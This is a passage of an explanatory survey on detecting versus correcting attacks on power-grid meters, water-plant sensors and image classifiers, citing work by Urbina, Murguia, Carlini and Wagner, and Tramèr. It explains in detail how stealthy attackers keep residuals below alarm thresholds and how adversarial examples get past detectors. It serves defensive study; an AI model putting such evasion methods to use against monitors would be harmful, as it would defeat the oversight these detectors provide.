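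To rule out every attack that fools the snapshot detector, the defender has to protect enough meters to work out every unknown angle, which takes at least one meter per angle. The 14-bus grid has 13 unknown angles, because one of the 14 is the reference, so the defender has to protect at least 13 meters. An attacker may need only four to fool the detector.

A defender who has protected that many meters can find the true state without a detector. If c = 0 is the only solution, the protected meters determine the state by themselves. The benefit therefore comes from verification, as it did for the learner with verified rewards. The unprotected meters can still reduce the effect of noise, and comparing them with the protected ones can reveal an attack.

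A meter may also be difficult to protect completely. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that encryption and authentication don't stop insiders with legitimate access, as in the Maroochy water breach, an attack on an Australian sewage system. These measures also don't stop someone from interfering directly with the physical process.

Bi and Zhang (2014) describe securing meters as the conventional defence and instead propose keeping some details of the grid secret, including the exact electrical properties of its lines. An attacker who uses the wrong value for line 2–3 in our example would leave a residual. But this secrecy may not be enough to protect a snapshot detector. Apart from noise, every honest set of readings has the form Hx, so the difference between two sets has the form Hc. An attacker who can record and change all the meter readings could add the difference between two old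 sets to the current ones without knowing H.

### Going beyond half the sensors

Two newer papers report results with more than half the sensors under attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Wei Liu, 2025) describes a method that calculates the state from different groups of sensors and looks for a value that turns up repeatedly. In one simulation, four of six sensors are under attack, and any single sensor is enough to calculate the state. The two unattacked sensors give the same state, while the four attacked ones give four different states, so the method picks the right one.

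The attack in this simulation is uncoordinated. It adds large, nearly constant errors to two sensors and unrelated waves to the other two. An attacker who knows the model and the control inputs could instead invent a false starting state and report what each of the four sensors would show. The false state would then turn up four times and the true one only twice. The attacker only has to run a simulation of the system to do this. Liu concedes that the method fails if the attacker can make enough of the calculated states agree, but considers this very hard. The same attack defeats Liu's second method, which checks whether successive estimates follow the system's equations, because the simulated ones do.

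So Liu goes beyond the limit only by assuming that the attacker doesn't coordinate the false readings. The paper also claims that the state is "correctable" whenever the unattacked sensors are enough to determine it, but the proof shows only that the true state is on a list of candidates. The rod is a counterexample to the claim. Any three sensors are more than enough to determine its temperature line, yet two false readings can leave the defender with two equally good answers.

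Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, keep the powerful attacker but give up on finding a single answer. Their method returns a set of possible states that is guaranteed to contain the true one, even if the attacker controls all but one of the sensors and switches between sensors over time. At each step, it does the following:

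1. It uses the physics to calculate every state that the system could have reached from the previous set.
2. For each sensor, it keeps only the states that are consistent with that sensor's reading.
3. It finds the states on which the sensors in each sufficiently large group agree.
4. It combines the results from all the groups into the new set.

In the example of the three thermometers, suppose that the room must be between 15 and 25 degrees, that honest readings are accurate to within half a degree, and that up to two thermometers may be false. If the readings are 24, 24 and 19, the room is either between 18.5 and 19.5 degrees or between 23.5 and 24.5. The method would discard a reading of 40 as impossible, so an attacker has to keep its false readings plausible.

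This guarantee needs a known range for the starting state and known limits on the noise. The honest sensors must also be enough to work out the state, so if only one is honest, it must be enough alone. The set can still be too large to be useful, because a plausible false state stays in it and the method must also track how that state could evolve.

When the defender can detect an attack but not correct it, the set of possible states can help in choosing a fallback action. If leaving the boiler off for ten minutes is acceptable at both 19 and 24 degrees, the controller can do that even if the defender can't tell which temperature is correct. If one possible state required heating and the other cooling, no single action would suit both, and the defender would need another source of information or a safe way to shut down.

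## A water treatment plant under slow, hidden attack

Comparing sensors with each other works only if the attacker leaves some of them alone. Many parts of a factory have a single sensor for each quantity, so the defender has to compare that sensor's readings with what the physics of the plant predicts. An attacker who knows the prediction can keep the readings close to it while gradually pushing the plant off course. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who never sets off the alarm and asked how much harm that attacker could still do.

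The experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore. It has six stages, which store the raw water, adjust its chemistry, filter out solids, remove chlorine, remove dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis, and store the clean water. Six small industrial computers run the plant, with another six in reserve.

### Too much acid

In the second stage, a controller keeps the water's pH near 7, which is neutral. When the pH probe reads above 7.05, the controller switches on a pump that adds hydrochloric acid, and it switches the pump off when the reading falls below 6.95. The water responds with a delay, so even in normal operation the pH swings well beyond these limits. Below a pH of 5, the acid damages the filter membranes, the pipes and the probes.

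Without a detector, an attacker who makes the probe report a constant pH of 8 can keep the acid pump running. In the simple model that Urbina and colleagues fitted to the plant, the acid takes effect 35 steps after the pump starts and then lowers the pH by 0.1 per step. Water at pH 7 would reach the damaging level after 55 steps. Running the pump on a timetable would stop false readings from affecting it, but the pump could not respond to real changes in the incoming water.

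The detector uses the model to predict each reading. The gap between the reading and the prediction is the residual, r. A momentary test (the paper calls it "stateless") looks at each residual alone and raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a threshold τ. A cumulative test ("stateful") is the CUSUM rule from the robot experiments, which keeps a running total:

$$S_{k+1}=\max(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-\delta)$$

It raises an alarm when the total S exceeds its own threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so S keeps falling back towards zero unless something is wrong.

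Urbina and colleagues set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. They then connected a device to the plant's internal network, which did not authenticate messages, so the device could change both readings and commands. When the device reported a falsely high pH, both tests raised an alarm. When it kept the acid pump running while reporting that the pump was off, only the cumulative test did. In the simple model, the pH then falls by 0.1 per step while the detector predicts a rise of 0.1. The steady residual of about 0.2 can be too small to trigger the momentary test, but it soon adds up in the cumulative one.

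The cumulative test also caught all the random attacks it was tested on, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%. But none of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector.

### How much each test lets through

An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can report the predicted value plus the largest residual the test allows. If the detector bases its next prediction on that false reading, the attacker can add another residual to the new prediction, and the errors accumulate.

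Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between the tests. A momentary test with a threshold of 0.5 allows a residual of 0.5 at every step, so after 100 steps the reported value can be off by 50. For a cumulative test that has not raised an alarm after n steps, the residuals can add up to at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}|r_k|\;\le\;\tau+n\delta$$

With δ = 0.05 and τ = 1, that is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. The attacker can use up the threshold in one step with a residual of 1.05, then add 0.05 at each of the other 99 steps.

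This comparison is unfair to the momentary test because the two tests may not give false alarms equally often. Suppose the normal residuals are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is ten standard deviations and would practically never give a false alarm. The defender could lower it to 0.2, which gives one false alarm in about 16,000 steps and limits the hidden error to 20. The cumulative test has roughly the same false-alarm rate with τ at about 0.4, which limits the error to about 5.4, so its advantage at equal false-alarm rates is about fourfold instead of eightfold.

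Over a long attack, δ matters much more than τ, because the attacker gains δ at every step but can use up τ only once. The defender can't make δ smaller than the average normal residual without causing constant false alarms. A more accurate model of the plant has smaller residuals, so the defender can set a smaller δ and limit a hidden attacker more tightly.

### A measure for attacks that never raise an alarm

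Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so the rate can't be used to compare them. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest deviation that a hidden attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it permits less deviation for the same time between false alarms. This measures how much harm the attacker can still do after a detector has reduced the set of feasible attacks, which McMahan and colleagues' argument does not establish.

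They use the time between false alarms because a rate can be misleading. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a detector that tests one reading per second would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes. They estimate this time by running the detector on data from normal operation and dividing the length of the recording by the number of alarms.

The measure has three practical difficulties, so the researchers used three kinds of experiment. Real plants provide the most realistic false alarms, but nobody is allowed to attack them. A testbed can be attacked, as long as the attacks don't break the equipment. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are the least realistic.

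### Results from the plant

For the acidity attack, Urbina and colleagues combined the cumulative test with three models of the plant. The most detailed nonlinear model limited the hidden attacker best, and the pH took more than five minutes to fall below 5. With a smaller nonlinear model or a linear one, it took less than three minutes. (In one plotted example, the smaller nonlinear model also kept the pH above 5 for four minutes, so its results varied.)

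None of the models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. The detector only delayed the drop by a few minutes, and without an alarm the operators would have no reason to act in that time. The comparison also covers only settings that produce a false alarm every half-minute to two minutes, which would be intolerable in a working plant. At settings with fewer false alarms, the attacker would probably need even less time.

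The results for a water tank were better. The controller closes the inlet when the water reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one. If the real level is 0.3 metres higher when the reported level reaches 0.8, the water has reached the overflow point.

The change in the tank's water level is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. With this model, Urbina and colleagues tried 20 hidden attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. The momentary test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it gave many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented all spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

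That is still more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which at this rate contain only about three false alarms. The true average time between false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 hours.

The tank result is also better than the formula suggests. The model uses one-second steps and the allowance δ was 0.002, presumably in metres. The formula would then let the hidden error grow by 0.12 metres a minute and reach 0.3 metres in two and a half minutes. The paper doesn't explain why attacks that lasted 40 minutes caused less error than this, so the setting might not be as safe as the experiment suggests.

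### Results from a working water utility

Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water facility with over 100 controllers. They replayed the recordings and calculated what a hidden attacker could have reported over ten minutes, without attacking the facility itself.

Only 3.2% of the recorded signals varied continuously, and most of the others never changed. The detector predicted each continuous signal from its own past values. The cumulative test again allowed less deviation than the momentary test when both had the same time between false alarms.

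An attacker can easily mislead a detector that predicts a signal only from its past, because the false readings become the basis for later predictions. Urbina and colleagues therefore looked for signals that rise and fall together. They found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs and tried one pair with a correlation of 0.9996. Predicting the two signals together reduced the hidden deviation with both tests, provided the attacker controlled only one of the signals. This is a statistical version of comparing redundant sensors, and it doesn't require a physical model of the plant.

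False alarms remain a problem. The longest average time between false alarms for a single signal in these results is about 1,000 seconds. If the facility monitored 100 signals this way and their false alarms were unrelated, its operators would see a false alarm about every ten seconds.

### How the controller changes the harm

Switching pumps on and off quickly enough to hide an attack would have damaged the testbed, so Urbina and colleagues simulated attacks on actuators instead. Their simulated power grid has to stay at 60 hertz while demand changes. The attacker replaces the commands that adjust the power supply, and the detector receives only the original commands and the true frequency.

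The cumulative test again did better, except at settings that gave a false alarm every two or three seconds. The choice of model mattered even more. The deviation was about a tenth as large with a model that takes the controller's commands into account as with one that uses only past frequencies.

They then compared two common controllers. A proportional (P) controller corrects in proportion to the current error. A proportional-integral (PI) controller also adds up past errors, so its correction keeps growing until the error disappears. The hidden attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz indefinitely under P control, but the frequency returned to that value under PI control.

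PI control helps because its correction keeps growing, and the detector's model predicts that this correction will bring the frequency back. The attacker must either let the frequency recover or cause a large residual, so eventually no attack can stay hidden. This is another reason to design the policy and the detector together, as in Santi and colleagues' work on compromised actuators.

In these simulations, however, the attacker could briefly cause a larger error with PI control than with P control. A sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators, so even a short attack may cause lasting harm. Several PI controllers working in parallel can also make a grid unstable, so operators often use integral control only in one central controller.

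PI control doesn't help against false sensor readings either. The controller removes the error in the reported frequency, not the real one, and the lasting harm is the same as with P control. Sensor attacks are also easier to hide than actuator attacks, because the attacker can choose exactly what the detector receives instead of having to predict how the plant will respond. The simulated attacker knew future electricity demand perfectly, so a real one would probably have to be more cautious and do less harm.

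### The states a hidden attacker can reach

A plant can go wrong in many ways at once, so engineers calculate the reachable set, which is every state that a hidden attacker could drive the plant into. If none of these states is dangerous, the attacker can't do serious damage without raising an alarm, however long the attack lasts.

The set has a limit only if old errors shrink over time. Suppose a hidden attacker can add an error of 0.05 at each step. If 90% of the error carries over to the next step, the total cannot exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If all of it carries over, as in a tank, the total grows steadily without limit. If errors grow by themselves, as with a robot that starts to fall, the total grows faster and faster.

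The exact set is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers calculate an ellipsoid that is certain to contain it. Murguia, Shames and colleagues (*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, 2018) did this for a simulated system with three state variables and three sensors. They measured the ellipsoid's volume and its distance from a set of dangerous states.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Volume | Distance from danger |
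|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 454 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 219 | 8.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 | −2.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 280 | 6.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,063 | −6.7 |
| All three | 4,300 | −23.0 |

A negative distance means that the ellipsoid overlaps the dangerous states. This doesn't prove that a hidden attack can succeed, because the ellipsoid is larger than the reachable set and the overlap may contain only states that the attacker can't reach. Murguia and colleagues note this, but at one point they still conclude from an overlap that a hidden attack can succeed. A positive distance does prove that the plant is safe from hidden attacks, as long as the model is accurate.

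Protecting sensor 2 is enough to make the distance positive, and it reduces the volume from 4,300 to 280. If only two sensors can be protected, Murguia and colleagues choose 2 and 3, which leaves the smallest volume. Protecting 1 and 2 would leave a larger volume but keep the plant slightly further from danger, at a distance of 8.6 instead of 8.1. A defender who knows which states are dangerous should probably use the distance to choose which sensors to protect.

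### Lower thresholds and more cautious estimators

A lower detection threshold also shrinks the reachable set, but it causes many more false alarms. In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) use a momentary test on the squared residual, scaled by its normal variance. For one sensor, a threshold of 6.63 gives false alarms at 1% of steps, and a threshold of 1.64 gives them at 20%. Because the test squares the residual, cutting the threshold to about a quarter only halves the largest residual that stays below it, while false alarms increase twentyfold.

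These thresholds assume that the noise follows a bell curve. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) shows that false alarms can be much more frequent if it doesn't. For two sensors, a threshold of about 6 gives a false alarm rate of 5% under bell-curve noise, but up to 33% under other noise with the same variance. To guarantee at most 5% for any such noise, the defender has to raise the threshold to 40, which lets a hidden attacker use residuals about 2.6 times as large.

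In their simulation with more extreme noise values, the standard threshold gave false alarms 29.8% of the time and the cautious one 0.8%. The 29.8% looks too high, because that kind of noise, with the variance they state, should exceed the standard threshold only about 6% of the time. The simulated noise may have been stronger than they intended. The general guarantee doesn't depend on the simulation.

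The defender can also make the plant rely less on its sensors. The controller uses an estimator that combines each new reading with the model's prediction. A hidden attacker can influence the estimate only through the weight on the reading. A weight of zero removes this influence, but the estimator then ignores the sensors completely, like the agent on the grid that memorised its route.

Murguia and Ruths therefore look for the weights that minimise the ellipsoid while limiting how strongly noise can affect the residual. In their example with two state variables, the weight given to the reading when estimating the first variable fell from 1.16 to 0.13, and the ellipsoid shrank. They didn't require the new estimator to follow real changes as quickly as the old one, so an engineer would have to check its speed separately. Murguia and colleagues extend the approach to redesigning the controller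 and the detector, while still requiring a set level of normal performance.

### Attacks that hide among false alarms

An attack that never raises an alarm may be detectable because normal operation raises some, as in the HalfCheetah experiment. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares this "zero-alarm" attack with a "hidden" attack that raises alarms exactly as often as normal operation does, which is 5% of steps in the paper's example.

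The hidden attack can be much worse. If the operators watch only how often the alarm goes off, the attacker can make the residual arbitrarily large in the 5% of steps that raise an alarm, so the reachable set has no limit. In simulations, however, the set grew noticeably only when the residual in those steps was at least ten times the threshold.

Anyone who looked at the size of such extreme readings would notice them. Murguia and Ruths suggest also monitoring the average and variance of the residuals, which restores a limit on the attack. Investigating every alarm would work too, but hardly anyone could do that when the detector raises a false alarm at one step in 20.

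### Occasional authenticated readings

The network in the Singapore plant accepted false messages because the messages carried no proof of where they came from. A sensor can add a message authentication code to each message, which only a device with the right secret key can compute. But the code takes up space in the message, and many industrial and vehicle networks have little to spare. A basic message on the network in most cars carries only 64 bits of data.

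*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) shows that if sensors authenticate their messages only occasionally, an attacker who stays hidden can cause only a limited error in the estimated state. This holds even if the attacker can falsify all the other messages from every sensor and knows in advance which ones will be authenticated. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of the messages was enough for satisfactory control under attack.

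The cumulative test from the invented example shows why. Suppose the sensor authenticates every 20th reading, and δ is 0.05 and τ is 1 as before. Over 20 steps, the residuals can add up to at most 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 without an alarm. The attacker has to move the reported value away from the truth and back again by the time the authentic reading arrives, and both movements cause residuals. The hidden error can therefore never exceed 1, whereas without authentication it reaches 6 after 100 steps and keeps growing.

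The momentary test with a threshold of 0.5 also benefits, but less. The attacker can move away for ten steps and back for ten, so the error can still reach 5.

Authentication is a form of verification, but here the detector makes a few verified readings much more useful. Authentication protects only the message, though. If someone dips the pH probe into a cup of alkaline solution, the probe will send correctly authenticated readings of that solution instead of the plant's water.

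### Recorded readings and test signals

A replay attack can stay hidden even if the attacker has no model of the plant. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It played back recorded normal readings while it interfered with the machines.

Random test signals can expose such a recording, as in the example of the boiler. If the controller sometimes ran the acid pump slightly longer than necessary, the real pH would dip a little after the usual delay, but a recorded pH would not. These test signals make normal control slightly worse, and they don't expose an attacker who can see the commands and simulate the response, as Urbina and colleagues' attacker could.

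### After the alarm

Urbina and colleagues describe responding to alarms as one of the biggest challenges for future work. Shutting the plant down stops the attack but also stops the water supply, and false alarms would trigger shutdowns when there is no attack. If each alarm stopped the plant for half an hour, the tank's setting of one false alarm every 170 minutes of operation would leave the plant idle about 15% of the time.

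An attacker who wants to interrupt the water supply could use the detector to do it. A single false reading far from the prediction would trigger a shutdown, and the attacker could send another as soon as the plant restarted. The attacker would not need patience or a model of the plant. As on the grid, the alarm helps only if the fallback does less harm than the attack would have done.

Urbina's co-author Alvaro Cárdenas had used a milder fallback in earlier work with other colleagues. After an alarm about the sensors, the controller ignored them and estimated the state of the plant from its own commands. The researchers mainly wanted to ensure that a false alarm never led to an unsafe state. The fallback works for a limited time, because errors in the estimate build up when no readings correct them. Disconnecting only the suspect sensor, as in Tadj's simulated food plant, keeps more information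 but requires knowing which sensor is giving false readings.

After an acidity alarm, the treatment plant could also shut down only the affected stage, stopping the acid pump and holding the water there while a technician tests a sample by hand. The later stages could keep running on the water already in their tanks. An attacker who set off the alarm on purpose would achieve little unless they could keep the stage closed until those tanks were empty.

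## Image classifiers that try to reject manipulated inputs

In the water plant, a detector could compare each reading with the value predicted from the plant's physics. An image classifier usually has no such prediction, because each photograph arrives alone and could show almost anything. A detector for images therefore has to decide from a single image whether someone has tampered with it.

Manipulated inputs are usually adversarial examples, images that look almost the same as genuine ones but that the classifier labels differently. For example, an attacker might alter an image of a truck so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it "frog".

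Researchers often study these classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with red, green and blue values, making 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The most common attack budget is 8/255, meaning the attacker can change every number by up to 8. Other budgets limit the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If we rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

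### What correction achieves

The main defence without detection is adversarial training, which applies the max-min idea from the first section to images. For each training image, the program looks for the change within the budget that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to label the changed image correctly. In a typical set-up, the search takes ten steps, each shifting every number in the image by up to 2/255 in the direction that increases the error.

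Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, estimates it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the leaderboard's figures as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
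| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure of 75.0%, which is not on the leaderboard. All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack fails. The figure for one classifier on the leaderboard fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when researchers used a different attack.

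Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attacker's budget. A classifier from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) scores 95% without an attack, 92% at 2/255 and 72% at 8/255. Robust accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the best figure on RobustBench at 8/255 is 42.7%.

Even a perfect training method might not reach 100% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

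Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5%, about six points more than the best robust one. If an attack always fools the ordinary classifier and all mistakes do equal harm, the robust one is right more often only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images.

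### Detection as the easier route

A detector seems to avoid this loss, because the defender can keep the accurate ordinary classifier and add a test that rejects suspicious images. Rejecting an image also looks easier than working out what it showed before the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that by 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting them.

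Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five gave no extra protection and three gave only a little. The remaining two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, attackers could get past all ten with changes too small to see.

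One of the detectors caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. An attacker who took the detector into account succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average.

Testing detectors one at a time doesn't rule out a better one, however. Tramèr later found a more general reason for doubt.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a good detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to half as large. The same factor of two separates detecting false sensors from correcting them, but there it applies to the number of sensors instead of the size of a change. For example, a machine that accepts only coins weighing exactly 4 or 8 grams never mistakes one kind for the other if someone changes a coin's weight by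 less than 4 grams, but we can be sure which kind it was only if the change is less than 2 grams.

Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier as one program that either labels an image or rejects it. The program is reliable on an image x up to distance e if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance e of x.

Now suppose that an attacker changes x by at most e/2, and the defender receives the altered image x̂. The defender can recover the right label as follows:

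1. Search all the images within e/2 of x̂ for one that the program accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within this range and the program accepts it.
2. Call the accepted image x′. It may not be the original, but it can't be far from it:

$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac e2+\frac e2=e$$

3. The program is reliable on x up to distance e, so any image it accepts within that distance gets the right label. The label of x′ is therefore the right label for x.

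If the program is reliable on 75% of images up to distance e, this procedure classifies at least 75% of images correctly under any attack up to e/2. The proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to e/2, the defender can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within e/2 of it. Suppose that an altered image at distance e from the original still got through with a wrong label. Every image within e/2 of it would then have that wrong label, including the one halfway to the original. But the halfway image is also within e/2 of the original, where the classifier is never wrong. (Tramèr states this result for every measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which some measures don't provide. The usual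 image distances do.)

Detection lets the defender handle larger perturbations, but only twice as large. The classifier that Tramèr used for comparison on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. In principle, the defender could turn it into a detector reliable on about 79% of images at 8/255. The best classifiers from the same project, which have no reject option, reach about 65% robust accuracy at 8/255.

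In exchange for these 14 extra points, the detector would accept and correctly label only 79% of unaltered images, while those classifiers get about 88% right. It also counts as reliable whenever it rejects an altered image, although a driverless car that rejects its picture of a stop sign still lacks the information that it has to stop. As in the water plant, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could trigger rejections on purpose.

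However, rejecting a manipulated input reveals the attack and may deter the attacker, while a robust classifier's correct answer does neither. Tramèr's measure leaves out this benefit too.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims for 14 published detectors. If a detector's designers report its false alarms, its misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate, the program must be reliable on at least

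$$1-(\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}+\text{ordinary errors})$$

of all images. One detector from 2021 had 20% false alarms and 19% misses, with a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time, which leaves 56%. The designers claimed this for Euclidean distances up to 4, so it implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best one that Tramèr knew of scored 10% at that distance, no better than a program that ignores the image and always answers "truck".

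The table shows this and six other claims on CIFAR-10.

| Year of the detector | Claimed to work up to | Implied robust accuracy at half that distance | Best comparable classifier in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 2019 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 2018 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| 2017 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | at least 43% | 36% |
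| 2019 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | at least 75% | 30% |
| 2021 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | at least 56% | 10% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than anyone had built. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. Most would be, but three would beat it by only two to seven points. None of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr concludes that the designers of each of the 12 had either made one by accident or, more probably, overestimated their detector.

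Several of these claims still look implausible after four more years of progress. The claim for the 2018 detector implies 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while today's best classifiers reach about 75% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

The claims were inflated mainly because most designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Some did try to evade their own detectors, but probably not well enough. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker could change each image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could reject without also rejecting real 8s. The designers still reported missing at most 5% of attacks.

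Certified defences provide a cleaner comparison, because their designers prove that no attack within the budget can succeed. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%. In both comparisons, the detector did almost as well as the classifier at twice the distance, which is close to what the proofs predict.

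### A search too large to run

The procedure in the proof is far too slow to use. To undo a change of up to 4/255, the defender may have to search every image in which each of the 3,072 numbers is up to four steps higher or lower. That is nine choices per number, or about 10^2931 images. Faster search methods can skip most of them, but no known faster method always finds an accepted image when one exists.

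A fast, reliable detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier of the same quality does. Tramèr accepts this but argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and fails only on new ones. Turning a detector into a classifier requires no further training data, so the detector's designers would also have solved the data problem.

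Later progress makes this argument less certain. Much of the recent improvement comes from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models, which are behind many image generators. In the results that Huang and colleagues compare, standard adversarial training reaches 55% at 8/255 without synthetic images, 63% with a million of them and 67% with 20 million. The diffusion model was trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so the gain came from more computing rather than new photographs.

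But this computing happens during training, whereas Tramèr's procedure needs it for each new image. Defences that do a lot of computing for each image have a poor record. RobustBench excludes those that run an optimisation for each image or rely on randomness because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks adapted to them often break them. So it is still unclear whether practical detectors could do much better than practical classifiers.

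### Information from outside the image

The proof also assumes that the detector judges one image at a time. An attacker who has no copy of the classifier often has to find an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different versions of an image and watching how the answers change. A detector can look for these near-duplicates, but it may accept the first altered image it receives. It therefore isn't reliable on single images, and the proof can't be used to turn it into a classifier.

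*AdvQDet* (2024) presents a detector that looks for near-duplicate queries. Against six attacks adapted to avoid this kind of monitoring, it raised an alarm after three queries on average, and none of the attacks succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against two older detectors. However, an attacker with a copy of the classifier can prepare the image in private and submit it only once, which leaves no duplicates to find.

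Physical context can also help detect manipulated images. A driverless car might have a map that shows a stop sign at the next junction. If its classifier labels the sign there as a speed limit sign, the car can reject the label regardless of how much the pixels were changed. An out-of-date map would cause false alarms, but an attacker who can only alter the image can't remove the contradiction. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures the sign's octagonal shape, works the same way.

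The detector then has information that ordinary image classifiers lack, so the comparison with them no longer applies. The proof still works if we treat the photograph and the map as a single input and allow the attacker to change only the photograph. But the resulting classifier also has the map, so we should expect it to do well. In this example, it could read the type of sign from the map. As with the protected power meters, the benefit comes from verification.

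The proof also depends on the measure of distance. Some attackers put a conspicuous sticker, or adversarial patch, on part of the scene, and researchers measure the attack by the size of the patch. Tramèr points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one small patch alters the top left corner of a photograph and another alters the bottom right. A single patch that made both changes would have to cover almost the whole photograph. The second step of the proof therefore fails for patches, so the proof puts no limit on how much easier it might be to detect them than to correct for them.

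### Newer detectors

Several recent papers test detectors against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a neural network, and tests it against attacks that try to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about transferring a detector from one network to another, uses the same kind of attack in its final evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends using a varied set of attacks, because even these tests can mislead if a poorly designed attack fails against a weak detector.

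*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector based on models that process both images and text. The detector was trained on one type of attack and still worked well on four others. Those four were not designed to evade it, so the paper also includes a separate test with attacks that were.

Its main results are AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Tramèr left out detectors with only a single AUC score, because that score doesn't give the rates of false alarms and misses at any particular threshold.

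When designers do report those rates, anyone can repeat Tramèr's check with current figures. On CIFAR-10, a claim that a detector is reliable on much more than 75% of images at 16/255 implies a better classifier at 8/255 than any in the table or in Wu, Song and colleagues' results. At 8/255, a claim above 92% would imply a classifier that does better at 4/255 than Huang and colleagues' does at 2/255. Either claim could be true, but would need much stronger evidence than a high detection rate against attacks that ignore the detector.

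## Language-model services that watch accounts as well as messages

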